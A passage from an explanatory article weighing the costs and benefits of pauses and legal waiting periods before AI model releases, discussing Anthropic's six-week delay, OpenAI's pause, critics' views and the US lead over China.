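| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay has little effect in the model because other research continues during it, so Anthropic will start in January with better methods than it had in November. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. The figures are medians of very wide distributions, and those for 60–90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

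The two to three days are only the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it wanted to be better prepared when the model exists, and its security staff get the full six weeks for that. If they use the time to close a route for stealing the weights, the delay has been worthwhile even if progress elsewhere hardly slows. But a few days is a very small gain if Amodei's aim is to let safety research catch up with the whole field.

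Outsiders can't easily check either measure. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in a developer's newsletter called Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. It still accepts that a delay took place, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

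### What waiting costs

Setting aside time for human checks helps most when it lets people find a mistake they can still undo. OpenAI's limited staff trial did this, and its September pause ended with the removal of internet access from training. The argument against such delays is that a careful company loses time that a careless rival may not. Amodei notes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead.

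OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays" to its work. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company also says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It therefore proposes common standards so that laboratories that take more precautions don't fall behind, but it doesn't say how anyone would enforce them.

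A legal waiting period would spread the burden among all US developers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also thinks that rules written for companies with many lawyers would protect those companies from competition. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it negotiates with China and, if the talks fail, to resume as slowly as it can without losing. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone, since the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause they don't join.

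How long the United States can wait alone depends on its lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project's largest estimate is that a 60–90-day wait would cause a five-month delay. If all US companies accepted the wait, they would probably stay ahead with an eight-month lead but might not with a four-month lead.
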